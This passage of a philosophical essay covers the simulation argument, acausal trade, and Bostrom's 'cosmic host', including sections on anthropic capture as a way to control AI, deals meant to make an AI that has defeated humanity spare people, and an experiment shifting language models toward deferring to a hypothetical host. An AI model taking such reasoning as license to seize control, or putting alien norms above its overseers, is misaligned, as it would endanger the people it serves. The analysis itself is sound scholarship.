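Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this is circular, because only someone who already accepts indifference has reason to keep the probability of heads at 10% in the changed story. Brian Weatherson makes a related objection in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005). He distinguishes risk, where you have good reason to assign a particular probability, as with a fair die, from uncertainty, where you don't. Suppose Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back, and Jane, who knows nothing about the horses, hears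 that he has won. She now knows that the die landed on two only if horse two won, so she is as uncertain about the die as she was about the race. Weatherson thinks that when Al wakes up, he becomes uncertain about the coin in the same way.

On this view, Al can treat the two possibilities alike without giving each 50%. He might instead give each a range of probabilities, from 20% to 80%. If torture and losing his plan are equally bad for Dr. Evil, he should surrender if his probability of being the duplicate is above 50%, so the same range doesn't settle whether he should surrender. This defence is only partial, because if torture is ten times as bad as losing his plan, he should surrender at any probability above one in eleven, and the whole range is above that.

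Weatherson also shows that indifference gives strange results if there are infinitely many duplicates. Suppose each duplicate has a hidden whole number on each leg, and every pair of numbers occurs exactly once. Whatever number is on Morgan's left leg, only finitely many numbers are that low and infinitely many are higher, so she should be certain that her right leg has the higher number. By the same reasoning, starting from her right leg, she should be certain that her left leg's number is at least as high. Weatherson finds this argument against indifference persuasive but not decisive.

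### The simulation argument

Bostrom used a similar principle to argue that we ourselves may be copies of a kind. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, considers civilizations that become "posthuman", with most of the technology that physics allows. They could run ancestor-simulations, detailed simulations of the whole mental history of people like their forebears. Let *f*ₚ be the fraction of civilizations at our level that become posthuman, *f*ᵢ the fraction of those that want to run ancestor-simulations, and *N* the average number that each of these runs. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then:

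*f*ₛᵢₘ = (*f*ₚ × *f*ᵢ × *N*) / (*f*ₚ × *f*ᵢ × *N* + 1)

If one civilization in a thousand becomes posthuman, one in a thousand of those is interested, and each interested one runs a billion simulations, then *f*ₚ × *f*ᵢ × *N* is 1,000 and about 99.9% of such people are simulated. Bostrom thinks *N* would be enormous, so at least one of these must be true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level become posthuman.
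2. Almost no posthuman civilizations want to run ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom argues that if the third is true, we should be almost certain that we live in a simulation. His analogy is a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If you know only that 60% of people have it, you should think there is a 60% chance that you do.

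The argument doesn't establish which of the three is true. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide our confidence roughly evenly between them. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites a later estimate by Bostrom of around a 20% chance that we live in a simulation.

The formula also wrongly assumes that civilizations that run simulations have as many people beforehand as those that don't. Carlsmith illustrates the mistake with two civilizations. One has 10 people and later runs 1,000 simulations of 10 people each. The other has a billion people and runs none. According to the formula, 99.8% of these people are simulated, but the true figure is about one in 100,000. Bostrom and Kulczycki proposed two repairs in *A patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011).

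### Trusting the evidence

Bostrom's confidence about *N* comes from estimates of computing power. He estimates that simulating all of human mental history would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations a second, so the simulation would need no more than a millionth of the operations it performs in one second.

Birch argues in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* (2012) that this reasoning undermines itself. It relies on our evidence about what computers can do, but assumes that we can't tell from our evidence whether our own hands are simulated. If we live in a simulation, the laws of physics outside it may be quite different, and our simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate one person.

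In Birch's version of the DNA example, only people without the stretch of DNA reliably hear the true percentage of people who have it. You hear that it is 60%. If you have the DNA, that figure may be wrong, so it is no longer obvious that you should put your own chance of having it at 60%.

Carlsmith therefore prefers a version that makes no claim about computing power. He argues that if most people with experiences like yours are simulated, whatever the reason, you should be confident that you are too, and that the rest of your evidence shouldn't change this. For example, if you think there is a 30% chance that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones by 999 to 1, you should think there is only a 0.03% chance that they do and you are unsimulated.

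This avoids Birch's objection but yields a weaker conclusion. Someone who finds that her beliefs break Carlsmith's rule could become more confident either that she is simulated or that simulations are rare. Carlsmith finds problems with every way of making the adjustment. Thomas (2023) goes further and argues that you are much more likely to be simulated than not, though Carlsmith doesn't think we have to accept this. In *Simulation expectation*, Thomas also warns against assuming that the odds would rise if we found many simulations running.

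Weatherson's earlier paper, *Are You a Sim?* (2003), argues against the step from "most people like me are simulated" to "I probably am". Suppose you once stubbed your toe while drinking beer, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument, and you are sure that hardly anyone else has done this. A "suman" is either an unsimulated human who has had that experience or a simulated person who hasn't. Almost nobody has had it, so if more than 90% of people are simulated, about 90% are sumans. By indifference, you should then conclude that you are probably simulated and also probably a suman. But because you have had the experience, you can be a suman only if you are not simulated, so the two conclusions can't both be right.

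Everyone agrees that you shouldn't apply indifference to being a suman, because you have evidence that bears on it. Weatherson asks why the same isn't true of being simulated. We may know of no reason why our experiences would be more likely in a human than in a simulation, without knowing that they are equally likely. Some philosophers also think that a person who sees a real dagger has different evidence from a simulated person who seems to see one, even if neither can tell the difference. Bostrom responded to both points in *The simulation argument* (2005). According to Birch, Bostrom also agrees that indifference applies only to what you should believe before you take your particular evidence into account. Weatherson concludes only that someone who believes most people like her are simulated may still be confident that she isn't, without being irrational.

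### Minds and costs

Bostrom assumes that a computer could have conscious experiences if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. If this is false, anyone who feels pain can conclude that she is not a computer simulation. Armstrong's guard could then ignore the AI, because there would be nobody for it to torture. But Dr. Evil would be no better off, since the Force could make his duplicate out of flesh and blood.

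Simulating a universe down to its smallest particles would take too much computing power, but Bostrom thinks simulators could leave most of it out. They could represent distant stars in little detail, and fill in microscopic details only when somebody looked through a microscope. If someone noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit her memory or rewind the simulation a few seconds and rerun it. He is less confident about simulating a posthuman civilization, which would need vast computers of its own. This might take so much computing power that simulators would stop the simulation just before a civilization reached that stage.

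### A superintelligence in doubt

If people can be unsure whether they are simulated, so can a superintelligence. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom observed that if nobody can be sure of living outside a simulation, everybody has some reason to behave well in case their simulators reward it, including people who are not simulated. Scott Alexander has since imagined superintelligences that use simulated lives as a reward. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applied the idea to controlling AI and called it "anthropic capture". An AI that takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation may do what it thinks the simulators want, even if there are no simulators.

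A person who doubts that simulations can be conscious might conclude that they aren't in one, but this reasoning wouldn't help the AI, because it knows that it is a computer program either way. It may also have more reason than we do to suspect a simulation, because others would want to study an AI that is about to take over a planet. But it might be harder than a human to simulate convincingly, because it could examine its surroundings far more closely, and simulating its thoughts may take about as much computing power as the AI itself uses.

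Suppose an AI has defeated humanity and wants as many resources as it can get. It could take the Sun and everything around it, or leave them to the humans. Let *c* be what it loses by sparing them if its world is real, and let *R* be what simulators who favour sparing them would give it outside the simulation. Let *r* be the probability that its world is real, and *p* the probability that it is being tested by simulators of this kind. If simulated resources are worth nothing to it, it should spare the humans if:

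*p* × *R* > *r* × *c*

The AI could reach about 10^22 stars, so giving up one would be a negligible loss. If the reward is 1,000 stars, a chance of slightly over one in a thousand of receiving it is enough to make the trade worthwhile.

The AI must also consider simulators who would reward it for doing the opposite. Let *q* be the probability that it is being tested by simulators who would pay the same reward for destroying the humans. In this table, sparing them costs one star, the reward is 1,000 stars, and *r* is close to 1:

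| Chance of a reward for sparing humans (*p*) | Chance of a reward for destroying them (*q*) | Expected gain from sparing them, in stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | +9 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.95% | −0.5 |
| 1% | 2% | −11 |

A larger reward can outweigh what the AI loses by sparing humans, but it doesn't help if *q* is as high as *p*. The AI may also lose more than one star. If it has to look elsewhere for its first materials, it will start expanding later, and some distant galaxies will move out of its reach in the meantime.

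### Paying for mercy from another branch

The AI needs a reason to think *p* is higher than *q*. In a 2024 post, David Matolcsi suggested that humans could provide one. If the Everett interpretation is right, humans may keep control of AI in some branches and lose it in others. Where they keep control, they could simulate the AIs that might have defeated them and reward those that spare the simulated humans. An AI that wins in another branch would then have reason to suspect it is in one of these simulations. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) credits Rolf Nelson with an earlier version of this proposal, and the 2007 blog post containing the guess about what Elga would do was also about deterring AIs.

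This is an offer rather than a threat, because an AI that accepts it gains more than it would if nobody ran any simulations. But humans must have enough resources to fulfil it. Suppose they win in a fraction *w* of branches and want the AI to leave them one star in every branch where they lose. An AI that cares about its total resources across all branches will agree if *w* × *R* is more than 1 − *w*.

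| Share of branches where humans win | Stars they must pay in each of those branches |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| One in a million | About a million |
| One in 10^22 | About 10^22, which is all they could reach |

Running more simulations doesn't make the offer more generous. Doubling the number of simulated AIs would double the odds that any given AI is simulated, but humans could then give each one only half as much. Dr. Evil's situation is different because the Force can torture a thousand duplicates almost as easily as one.

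Even a million stars would be a tiny share of 10^22, so it seems humans could easily fulfill the offer unless they almost never win. But a 10% chance of winning doesn't necessarily mean that humans win in a tenth of all branches. Controlling a superintelligence may be either fairly easy or extremely hard, and we don't know which. If it is extremely hard, humans lose in nearly every branch, including nearly all those that resemble ours, so very few branches contain humans who could hand over the stars.

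Nate Soares had argued against hopes of this kind in "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things". An AI that reasons well about acausal trade cooperates with agents who can make it worthwhile, and humans who have lost control of their planet have nothing to offer. Matolcsi's proposal answers this objection only if humans in another branch, who kept control of their planet, provide the reward instead. By the time they can provide it, they have already succeeded, and doing so can't cause an AI in another branch to do anything. An AI that follows causal decision theory could accept the offer, since it might be in the simulation, but the humans would need a reason other than its causal effects to honour it, such as having promised or choosing updatelessly.

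It is also unclear how much good the deal would do. *Karma Tests* points out that if an AI will give up a star only when it gets at least a star elsewhere, the deal gives humans no more stars in total. For someone who only wants as many happy people as possible, it achieves nothing. *Karma Tests* also argues that the deal wouldn't help a selfish person, because the surviving versions of her could make more copies of themselves with fewer resources than rescuing the others would take. This argument is less convincing, since a person about to die may not be consoled by an extra copy in another branch. Someone who thinks that letting eight billion people live matters more than the last few of 10^22 stars should still want the deal.

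### If we are in a simulation ourselves

Tom Davidson's post *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* considers the possibility that we are in one of these simulations. Our civilization seems close to being able to make binding deals with distant agents, which is when a potential trading partner would most want to examine it. Davidson expects people who simulated us for entertainment or research to sell what they learned to traders, who would then need to run fewer simulations of their own.

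One commenter replied that people often produce information useful to others without selling it. Another pointed out that someone might simulate us so late in the history of the universe that all the important deals had already been made. Simulations for entertainment might also be misleading. If the makers ran an event ten times and kept the most exciting version, traders would learn little about how such events usually turn out.

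A more basic objection is that nobody has a decision theory good enough to establish that acausal trade happens. Even if it does, our simulators might not accept such trades, or we might have nothing they want. Davidson's defenders answer that only some powerful agents need to trade, and that even causal reasoners can make deals based on simulations. The second point holds for an agent that thinks it may be in a simulation, but it doesn't show that anyone outside has a causal reason to keep the deal.

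Commenters also disagreed about whether each civilization would leave the helping to others because it is so unlikely to be simulated. One answer is that if a trillion civilizations each simulate a thousand others, each is simulated a thousand times on average. Every civilization could then help only those it had seen helping the civilizations they simulated. But to check this, it would have to simulate their simulations, which could take a great deal of computation. Even then, our simulators might only be watching for fun.

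### Karma tests

*Karma Tests* tries to address the case where humans almost never win. If an AI could prove that humans lose in practically every branch, it would know that no human would ever reward it. The post therefore proposes simulations that mislead their inhabitants about logic. For example, the simulators might create a world ruled by old ladies who can do magic. Whenever the ladies reason that magic is impossible, the simulators edit their thoughts so that magic seems mathematically certain. Believing that nobody could challenge them, the ladies decide how to treat everyone weaker.

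Afterwards the simulators reveal themselves, give kind rulers control of real resources, and let cruel ones live as ordinary citizens. They avoid harsh punishments because they might be in a test too. If such tests are common, no AI can be sure that it has really won, however good its proof seems. The hope in the post is that an AI would therefore spend about a billionth of its resources on kindness, which could still be trillions of stars.

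One commenter objected that a few humans' plans are very little evidence about what happens elsewhere in the universe. The commenter added that a civilization that never had trouble controlling its AIs would have no reason to run such tests, and that it may never be possible to deceive every part of a superintelligence's mind. The author replied that the AI only has to be unable to rule out that it is being tested, and that any civilization with a conflict in which one side feared total defeat might run similar tests. The author also said the simulators could test less intelligent rulers, who would be easier to fool.

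The post suggests that the reward might be so large that even a remote chance of receiving it would justify being kind. This makes the proposal more like Pascal's mugging than the author admits, because an equally large reward for cruelty would be just as hard to rule out.

Matolcsi doubted that an AI could work out what the simulators wanted. They might care about humans, octopuses or rocks, and if they were crystal people, they might want the AI never to break a stone. The author answered that there are enough stars for the AI to be kind to every weaker creature, and that evolution probably produces few beings who want others to suffer. Matolcsi replied that beings in a world with different logic might not have evolved. He added that the AI could not assume that simple rules such as "be kind to existing agents" were more likely than complicated ones, because that assumption depends on the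 mathematics the AI has been told to doubt.

He thinks trade across different versions of logic may eventually be worth trying but might not work at all. He would start with branches that split from ours after the release of ChatGPT, where the possible winners are various human groups and AIs whose values we can at least guess. Once those winners had reached an agreement, they could try to extend it to winners in branches that split off earlier, and only later to worlds with different facts or logic.

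## From many superintelligences to a shared moral order

If superintelligences really do bargain across branches and universes, their separate deals might add up to one set of rules that they all follow. The blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Hour I First Believed*, took this thought far enough to arrive at something like God. He published the post on 1 April, during Passover. Jewish tradition, he explained, lets laypeople speculate about God only at Passover, and atheist tradition only on April Fools' Day. He offered it as speculation, but the argument has definite steps:

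1. Every universe that mathematics can describe without contradiction exists, and simpler universes exist "more" than complicated ones. Alexander takes this picture from Tegmark.
2. In each universe, life arises and eventually builds a superintelligence that takes complete control.
3. The superintelligences can't affect one another's universes, but they can work out what the simplest ones contain.
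4. They trade acausally. For example, one that wants paperclips spares a primitive civilization, and in return one that wants to protect sentient beings turns an uninhabited star into paperclips.
5. Arranging each trade separately is inefficient, so they all replace their own values with an average of everyone's.
6. Any of them might have been weak, so they give the values of weak members as much weight as those of strong ones.
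7. They now maximize the total utility of everyone willing to join, which is what utilitarians think morality requires.

Alexander concludes that an all-knowing, logically necessary entity spans all possible worlds and is identical to the moral law. In his account, it cares how humans behave, partly because some of its members come from altruistic species and partly because we may one day build another member. It might reward good people by simulation capture, which means running a thousand copies of someone as she dies and letting the copies live on. One commenter thought this made consciousness too mystical, because if making copies of you near another star drained consciousness from you here, the copying could send signals faster than light.

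The argument can do without the afterlife, but it depends on the mathematical multiverse, which includes every consistent set of physical laws and so goes well beyond the infinite space of ordinary cosmology. Ranking universes by simplicity also requires a language for describing them, and different languages give different rankings. Since the superintelligences average their values, the choice of language affects what the merged entity wants. That entity may want very little. If every possible superintelligence exists, then for each one that wants paperclips there is another that wants to destroy them, and their wishes cancel out if the two have equal weight.

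### Predicting another universe

*Universes Out of Sync* (Heinen 2022), an article in an undergraduate philosophy journal, argues that the superintelligences could never predict one another well enough to trade.

Heinen starts with perfect simulations. A perfect simulation of a universe would be exactly like a real one, so he counts it as real. But Alexander assumes that real universes can't communicate, so a superintelligence couldn't observe its own simulation or learn anything from it.

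This objection confuses a universe with a copy of it. Alexander rules out signals between the superintelligences' universes. If A runs a copy of B's universe on its own computer and reads the output, the signal never leaves A's universe. In the same way, a clerk in one of the two payroll offices can read her own printout and know what the other office has printed. Heinen comes closer to a real difficulty when he adds that watching the simulation would change the watcher. If B is also watching A, this leads to the regress that FairBot avoids by using proofs.

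Heinen then considers imperfect simulations, in which small errors would grow until the simulation no longer matched the original. A couldn't detect this without seeing the original. A simple superintelligence also couldn't keep up with a more complex one. To keep up with each other, they would all have to limit their own complexity, but they could agree on this limit only by acausal trade, which already requires the limit.

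Trade doesn't need this much precision, just as Newcomb's problem doesn't need a perfect predictor. A only has to predict whether B follows a certain policy, and FairBots with different proof limits can still cooperate. Heinen's objection does count against Alexander's version, in which superintelligences know exactly what is in other universes at every moment. It also suggests that the weak members of the pact, who have the most to gain from an agreement, would understand the strong ones poorly.

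Heinen's last objection is that we don't understand consciousness, so we can't assume it is mathematical. This matters for the simulated afterlife, but a superintelligence could trade without being conscious.

### Merging values

Alexander introduces the merger of values, or "values handshake", with two AIs that meet while expanding from different galaxies. One wants paperclips and the other thumbtacks. A war would waste resources, might leave the winner too weak to face a third party, and might drive the loser to destroy everything. If both can predict that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning, they could avoid the war by rewriting themselves as a single AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60 to 40 ratio.

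Merging can work better than dividing the territory. Suppose two planets each have 100 units of metal. A unit from the first makes 10 paperclips or 2 thumbtacks, and a unit from the second makes 2 paperclips or 10 thumbtacks. If each AI gets half of each planet, they make 600 paperclips and 600 thumbtacks. A merged AI would use each planet's metal for the product it suits best and make 1,000 of each.

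But merging can also leave one side with nothing. Suppose the merged AI has 200 units of metal, each of which can make 10 paperclips or 10 thumbtacks, and it values a paperclip at 0.6 and a thumbtack at 0.4. It will then make 2,000 paperclips and no thumbtacks, so the thumbtack AI would have done better to fight. The thumbtack AI could insist on a formula that guarantees it 40% of the output, but then the two AIs have to bargain over the formula before they merge.

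Superintelligences in separate universes have no war to avoid, since each already controls everything it can reach. Joining the pact would still be better for a selfish superintelligence, but only if it expects to gain more from other universes than it gives up in its own, which is also the condition for cooperation in Treutlein's model of ECL. A superintelligence that follows causal decision theory wouldn't join, however sane it was. So Alexander is wrong that joining would always be better for a selfish superintelligence and that every sane one would therefore join.

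### Counting the weak

A pact that weighted its members by strength would look more like an empire than morality. Alexander uses a comparison with counterfactual mugging to make the pact impartial. He imagines a poor man telling a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. The poor man says he had resolved beforehand that, if he became the rich one, he would give to the other man if he predicted that the other would have done the same in his place. Alexander likens this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. He admits to skipping over some complications, such as whether the poor man can predict anyone's thoughts and whether he made the resolution before he knew he was poor.

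Even without those complications, only some agents would want this insurance. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two AIs gets 90 units of resources and which gets 10. These are the expected values for each AI before the toss:

| | Each keeps what it gets | They share equally |
|---|---|---|
| Value grows with the square root of resources | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Value is proportional to resources | 50 | 50 |

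An AI that only wants as many paperclips as possible is in the bottom row. It loses as much from sharing when it is strong as it gains from sharing when it is weak, so it has no reason to prefer equality behind the veil of ignorance.

The final step, from the members' total utility to the moral law, is also doubtful. Utilitarians want to maximize welfare, whereas an AI's utility function describes whatever the AI pursues. If most members want paperclips, they will mostly make paperclips under the pact, even though this improves nobody's life. Animals and infants can't join, so they count only if some member cares about them. Alexander expects many members to have altruistic values because the species that built them did. If he is right, the morality comes from those species rather than from the bargaining.

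### Ordinary decency

In 2023 Critch proposed a more modest idea, which he calls acausal normalcy. Instead of looking for particular trading partners, a civilization can produce what distant civilizations in general would value, so that many of them have reason to reward it. Civilizations could also agree on rules against harming one another, and refuse certain kinds of trade to support those rules.

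Distant civilizations can agree on such rules without contact only if many different minds would think of them. Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries, which means not crossing a boundary without the consent of whoever is on the other side. Cells have membranes, people have skin, and families and countries have fences and borders. An alien seems more likely to arrive at "ask before you enter my home" than at "copy this season's fashions". On a larger scale, aliens should get our consent before they visit Earth or fill our surroundings with copies of themselves.

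Critch thinks that moral philosophers have long done roughly this kind of reasoning, and that it supports familiar values such as honesty, nonviolence and charity. He doesn't think these norms enforce themselves. People often break them, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them, so he doesn't think the norms make AI safe. He also tries to reassure readers who fear that acausal norms might require humanity to give up on its own survival, arguing that most species that exist want to exist and would be unlikely to agree on a rule against it.

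But many rules can hold just because everyone expects everyone else to follow them. Payor's lemma, which Critch relies on, explains how a norm could sustain itself without contact, but not why the norm would be kind, because the lemma's proof works for any statement. If the members of a group are all disposed to respect boundaries once they can prove the right conditional about respecting boundaries, they will respect them, and the same proof applies if they are disposed in the same way to seize whatever weaker members own. The rule "take what you can hold" is also about as simple as "ask first".

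One commenter on Critch's idea thought that powerful civilizations would have less interest in cooperating, as in trades between unequal partners. They might not know how they rank against others, which would give them some reason for restraint. The commenter saw no reason why this uncertainty should exactly cancel out their advantage, and leaned towards giving more weight to the norms of powerful civilizations.

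It is also unclear whose boundaries count. A farmer whose fence is respected may still slaughter the animals inside it, violating their boundaries. A civilization of predators might regard respect for prey's boundaries as a strange local custom.

These doubts matter little in daily life, because people already have good reasons not to lie or break into one another's homes. The acausal argument would change what we do only where it conflicted with ordinary morality, and there we would have little reason to trust it.

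### The cosmic host

Bostrom introduced the idea of a cosmic host in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom, 2022). He develops it in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024), a draft written mostly as an outline.

Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because there are several ways it could. If we live in a simulation, whoever runs it is at least part of the host. If space is infinite or very large, it probably contains very advanced civilizations, and there may also be other universes. The host might also be a god, or a superintelligence that humans build later.

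The probability that we are simulated depends partly on whether the Everett interpretation is correct. Suppose a fair quantum coin toss decides whether somebody builds a computer and runs 1,000 simulations of our history. If only one outcome happens, and we reject the self-indication assumption, we have about a 50% chance of being simulated. If both outcomes happen in different branches, each with half the weight, the simulated histories have a combined weight of 500 and the original history has a weight of 1, so we are almost certainly simulated. But the expected number of simulations is 500 in both cases, so Bostrom doubts that the difference matters to someone who cares impartially about everything that exists.

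The host might have many members with conflicting aims, unlike Alexander's merged entity. Bostrom suggests several ways they could still come to share norms. Advanced societies might develop towards the same values, perhaps with the help of AI advisers. Members might settle on rules through contact or by modelling one another. Nearly all AIs that escape their makers' control might end up with the same wrong goal. The host could also influence places it can't reach by adjusting how it treats things the people there care about.

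### Why the host might want superintelligence, and when

Bostrom argues that if we build a superintelligence, it should be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates with the cosmic host and respects its norms. The superintelligence could still use some resources for its own purposes. How much say it got would depend on the cosmic order, not on what we consider fair. That order might allot one vote per civilization or one per joule of available energy.

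Humans make poor cosmic citizens because we know little about the host's norms, seldom care about them, and have hardly any power beyond Earth's surface. A superintelligence might do better on all three counts, so a host that cares about our region may want us to build one. A superintelligence that shared the host's aims would pose little risk to the host, since it could shut itself down if it found that the host preferred it not to exist. But one prone to conflict might be worse for the host than no superintelligence at all.

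It would be easy to read this as an argument for building superintelligence as fast as possible. Bostrom does write that the host might favour a short timeline, but he distinguishes three effects of delay:

- The passage of time itself appears, tentatively, to matter comparatively little to the host.
- The effect on whether we ever build superintelligence appears, tentatively, to be important and to favour shorter timelines.
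- The effect on what the superintelligence is like may be important, but it is very unclear whether earlier or later would be better for the host.

He concludes that, other things being equal, the host appears to disfavour delays that make it significantly more likely that we never build superintelligence. If a delay doesn't do that, the host may prefer that we first solve the alignment problem (how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend), provided the resulting AI is friendly enough to the host.

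Bostrom worries more about pauses that are long or likely to lead to further pauses than about short, self-limiting ones. He compares two six-month pauses. In the first, a developer about a year ahead of its closest competitor works out how to build superintelligence, then voluntarily waits to double-check its safety mechanisms. This pause is self-limiting because competitors will eventually catch up. In the second, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban everyone from running advanced AI models shortly before superintelligence becomes possible. Bostrom thinks the ban carries a greater risk that nobody ever builds superintelligence, because opinion may harden and the enforcement agencies may grow while it is in force. Humanity might also die out during the wait, or a regime might use AI censorship and lie detectors to suppress dissent permanently.

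Much depends on "other things being equal", because a delay could also change the chance that a superintelligence is a good cosmic citizen. Suppose a good citizen is worth 1 to the host, a hostile superintelligence −1, and no superintelligence 0. If we build one now, and it has a 60% chance of being a good citizen and a 40% chance of being hostile, the host's expected value is 0.2. Suppose a delay creates a 10% chance that we never build one, but raises the chance of a good citizen to 70% if we do. The expected value is then 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the host should welcome the delay. If the delay left the chance of a good citizen at 60%, the expected value would be 0.18, and the host should oppose it.

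In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines delay without mentioning the cosmic host's wishes. He sets aside aliens, simulations and noncausal decision theories, which he considers important but harder to handle, and counts only the interests of people alive today. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. His case against long delays therefore neither depends on the cosmic host nor gives any reason to believe in it.

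### What the host would have to be like

A forum analysis from March 2026 lists five assumptions behind Bostrom's argument, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Advanced civilizations and superintelligences are rational in some sense we would recognize.
2. At least some of them can coordinate over cosmic distances.
3. They have stable preferences about the universe at large.
4. Some of these preferences bind us morally, or give us prudent reasons to comply.
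5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

Life on Earth gives little support to the idea that intelligence leads to advanced technology. Octopuses are clever and have dexterous arms, but they have not developed technology like ours, perhaps because they have no need for it. Human technology may be an accident of our history. A treaty between civilizations around distant stars might also take millennia to negotiate, and each side could check compliance only where their territories met.

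Many advanced civilizations might also not want to shape the cosmos. They might hide for fear of attack, or stay small because large computers produce more waste heat than they can shed. Some might lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for them to compute more efficiently. If these civilizations woke up and rejected the host's rules, it isn't obvious why we should side with the host. We would have less reason to follow its norms if most advanced civilizations didn't belong to it.

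Even if all these civilizations agreed, we might not find out what they had agreed on. Bostrom accepts that, without a message from the host, we may have no evidence of its moral views except our own moral thinking. He suggests asking how a neutral observer would see our disputes, and keeping our options open until we know more. The forum analysis goes further and proposes norms that many kinds of mind might share, such as holding accurate beliefs, giving some weight to every being with moral status, preventing extreme suffering first and preferring reversible choices. The list is attractive, but it is close to what readers of this literature already value, as we would expect if people were projecting their own morality onto other civilizations.

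### Asking language models

A follow-up to this analysis, *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (artificial superintelligence), tests whether written instructions can lead today's language models to side with a cosmic host. It started from a 37-clause constitution modelled on one that Anthropic had published for its AI. Six simulated delegates then proposed changes to every clause. The project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists the delegates as a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a member of the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy and a representative of the host. A language model combined their proposals into two constitutions, one that put the probability that the host exists at 10% and one that put it at 90%.

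The models under test read a constitution and then responded to 30 dilemmas set in imagined worlds. For each one they had to choose between human welfare, reducing suffering and the host's norms. Most of the tests consisted of only three runs. This table gives the change in how often models chose the host after reading the 90% constitution, compared with no constitution:

| Model | Change in percentage points |
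|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3 |

Gemini 3 Pro chose the host 35% of the time, up from 18%. GPT-5.1 chose it less often than before. Opus 4.5 chose human welfare 18 percentage points less often, but it mostly chose reducing suffering instead.

The researcher also wrote a constitution that described only how to choose policies that agents in general could follow, without mentioning aliens, simulations or human welfare. It had a larger effect on the two Gemini models, which chose the host 25 and 26 points more often than with no constitution, so these models weren't just reacting to cosmic vocabulary. But this version also left out a rule that gave absolute priority to preventing suffering, which could explain some of the difference. In one dilemma, where trillions of simulated beings were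 suffering, that rule led several models to abandon the host.

The 90% constitution also changed the models' answers to Newcomb-like questions. Gemini 3 Pro moved 29 points towards evidential decision theory (EDT). Opus 4.5 moved 12 points towards EDT, but its support for the host rose by only 4 points, so leaning towards EDT doesn't necessarily lead to deference to a cosmic host.

In longer conversations, the models criticized the idea better than they defended it. Claude Opus 4.1, instructed to be slightly sympathetic to the host, gave up the position by about the 24th turn. Gemini 3 Pro twice insisted that its constitution expressed high confidence in the host, although the text put the probability at roughly 10%.

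These are exploratory results from small samples, and language models wrote both the dilemmas and the constitutions. Reading a constitution is also different from training on one. It would be useful to test Gemini with a scrambled constitution of the same length. If its answers shifted just as much, the model was probably not following the reasoning in the original.

The tests give no sign that capable minds converge on the same values. *ECL-pilled models* found that Claude models tended to favour human welfare and OpenAI's models to favour reducing suffering. *Is friendly AI an attractor?* asked 22 models from five companies how they would want to change themselves. They all rejected clearly harmful changes, but otherwise their answers differed sharply from company to company. Superintelligences might still converge even though today's models don't. But agreement among today's models would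 be weak evidence about aliens' values, because the models learned from much the same human writing.

### Prudence and obligation

Bostrom thinks that if a host exists and we know its norms, we have a prudential reason to follow them, because the host may treat us according to how we behave. People have the same kind of reason to obey a powerful government, and it is no weaker if the government is cruel. The March 2026 analysis makes a related distinction, classing a rule as domination rather than a norm if it holds only because a stronger party can impose it while losing almost nothing.

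Bostrom therefore also offers moral reasons. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have a duty to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to get your way. A guest should follow the rules of the house, including odd ones, and a new immigrant should obey laws he had no part in making. These comparisons are persuasive partly because the passenger, the guest and the immigrant can find out what others want from them. The cosmic host has not told us what it wants, and unlike a guest, we did not choose to enter its domain.

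He also argues that if there are moral truths, far more capable minds probably know them better than we do. Their agreement is good evidence of those truths if they reached their views independently, like a thousand judges who each examine a case and come to the same verdict. The more the host's norms are a product of bargaining, as in Alexander's pact, the more they reflect what suited the parties, and the less their popularity is evidence of what is right.

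Bostrom's boldest suggestion is that morality may partly consist of cosmic norms. On that view, making paperclips might become a duty if paperclip AIs came to dominate the cosmos. He allows that morality might consist of idealized norms rather than actual ones. This would avoid the problem if idealizing the norms removed the duty to make paperclips, but then we would need a standard for what counts as an improvement, and the host's actual preferences couldn't provide it.

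Bostrom notes that a superintelligence would comply with the host's norms if doing so was prudent, but might need moral motives of its own to comply for moral reasons. It may also lose some of its prudent reasons as it learns more. For example, someone who doesn't yet know whether she will be rich or poor has a selfish reason to support fair rules. Once she learns that she is rich, she will keep to them only if she cares about fairness or still follows the policy that looked best before she knew.

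## Moral luck when outcomes depend on correlated choices

Moral luck occurs when we rightly judge someone for what she doesn't control. Bernard Williams coined the term, and he expected it to sound like a contradiction. We tend to think that morality, unlike wealth, is immune to luck, an idea that Williams and Thomas Nagel challenged in a pair of papers in 1976. There may be much more moral luck if our choices are tied to those of distant copies we know nothing about.

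### Judging people for what they don't control

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) starts from the control principle, according to which we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. If a woman steps on your toes because somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her once you find out. It follows that we shouldn't judge two people differently if they differ only in things outside their control.

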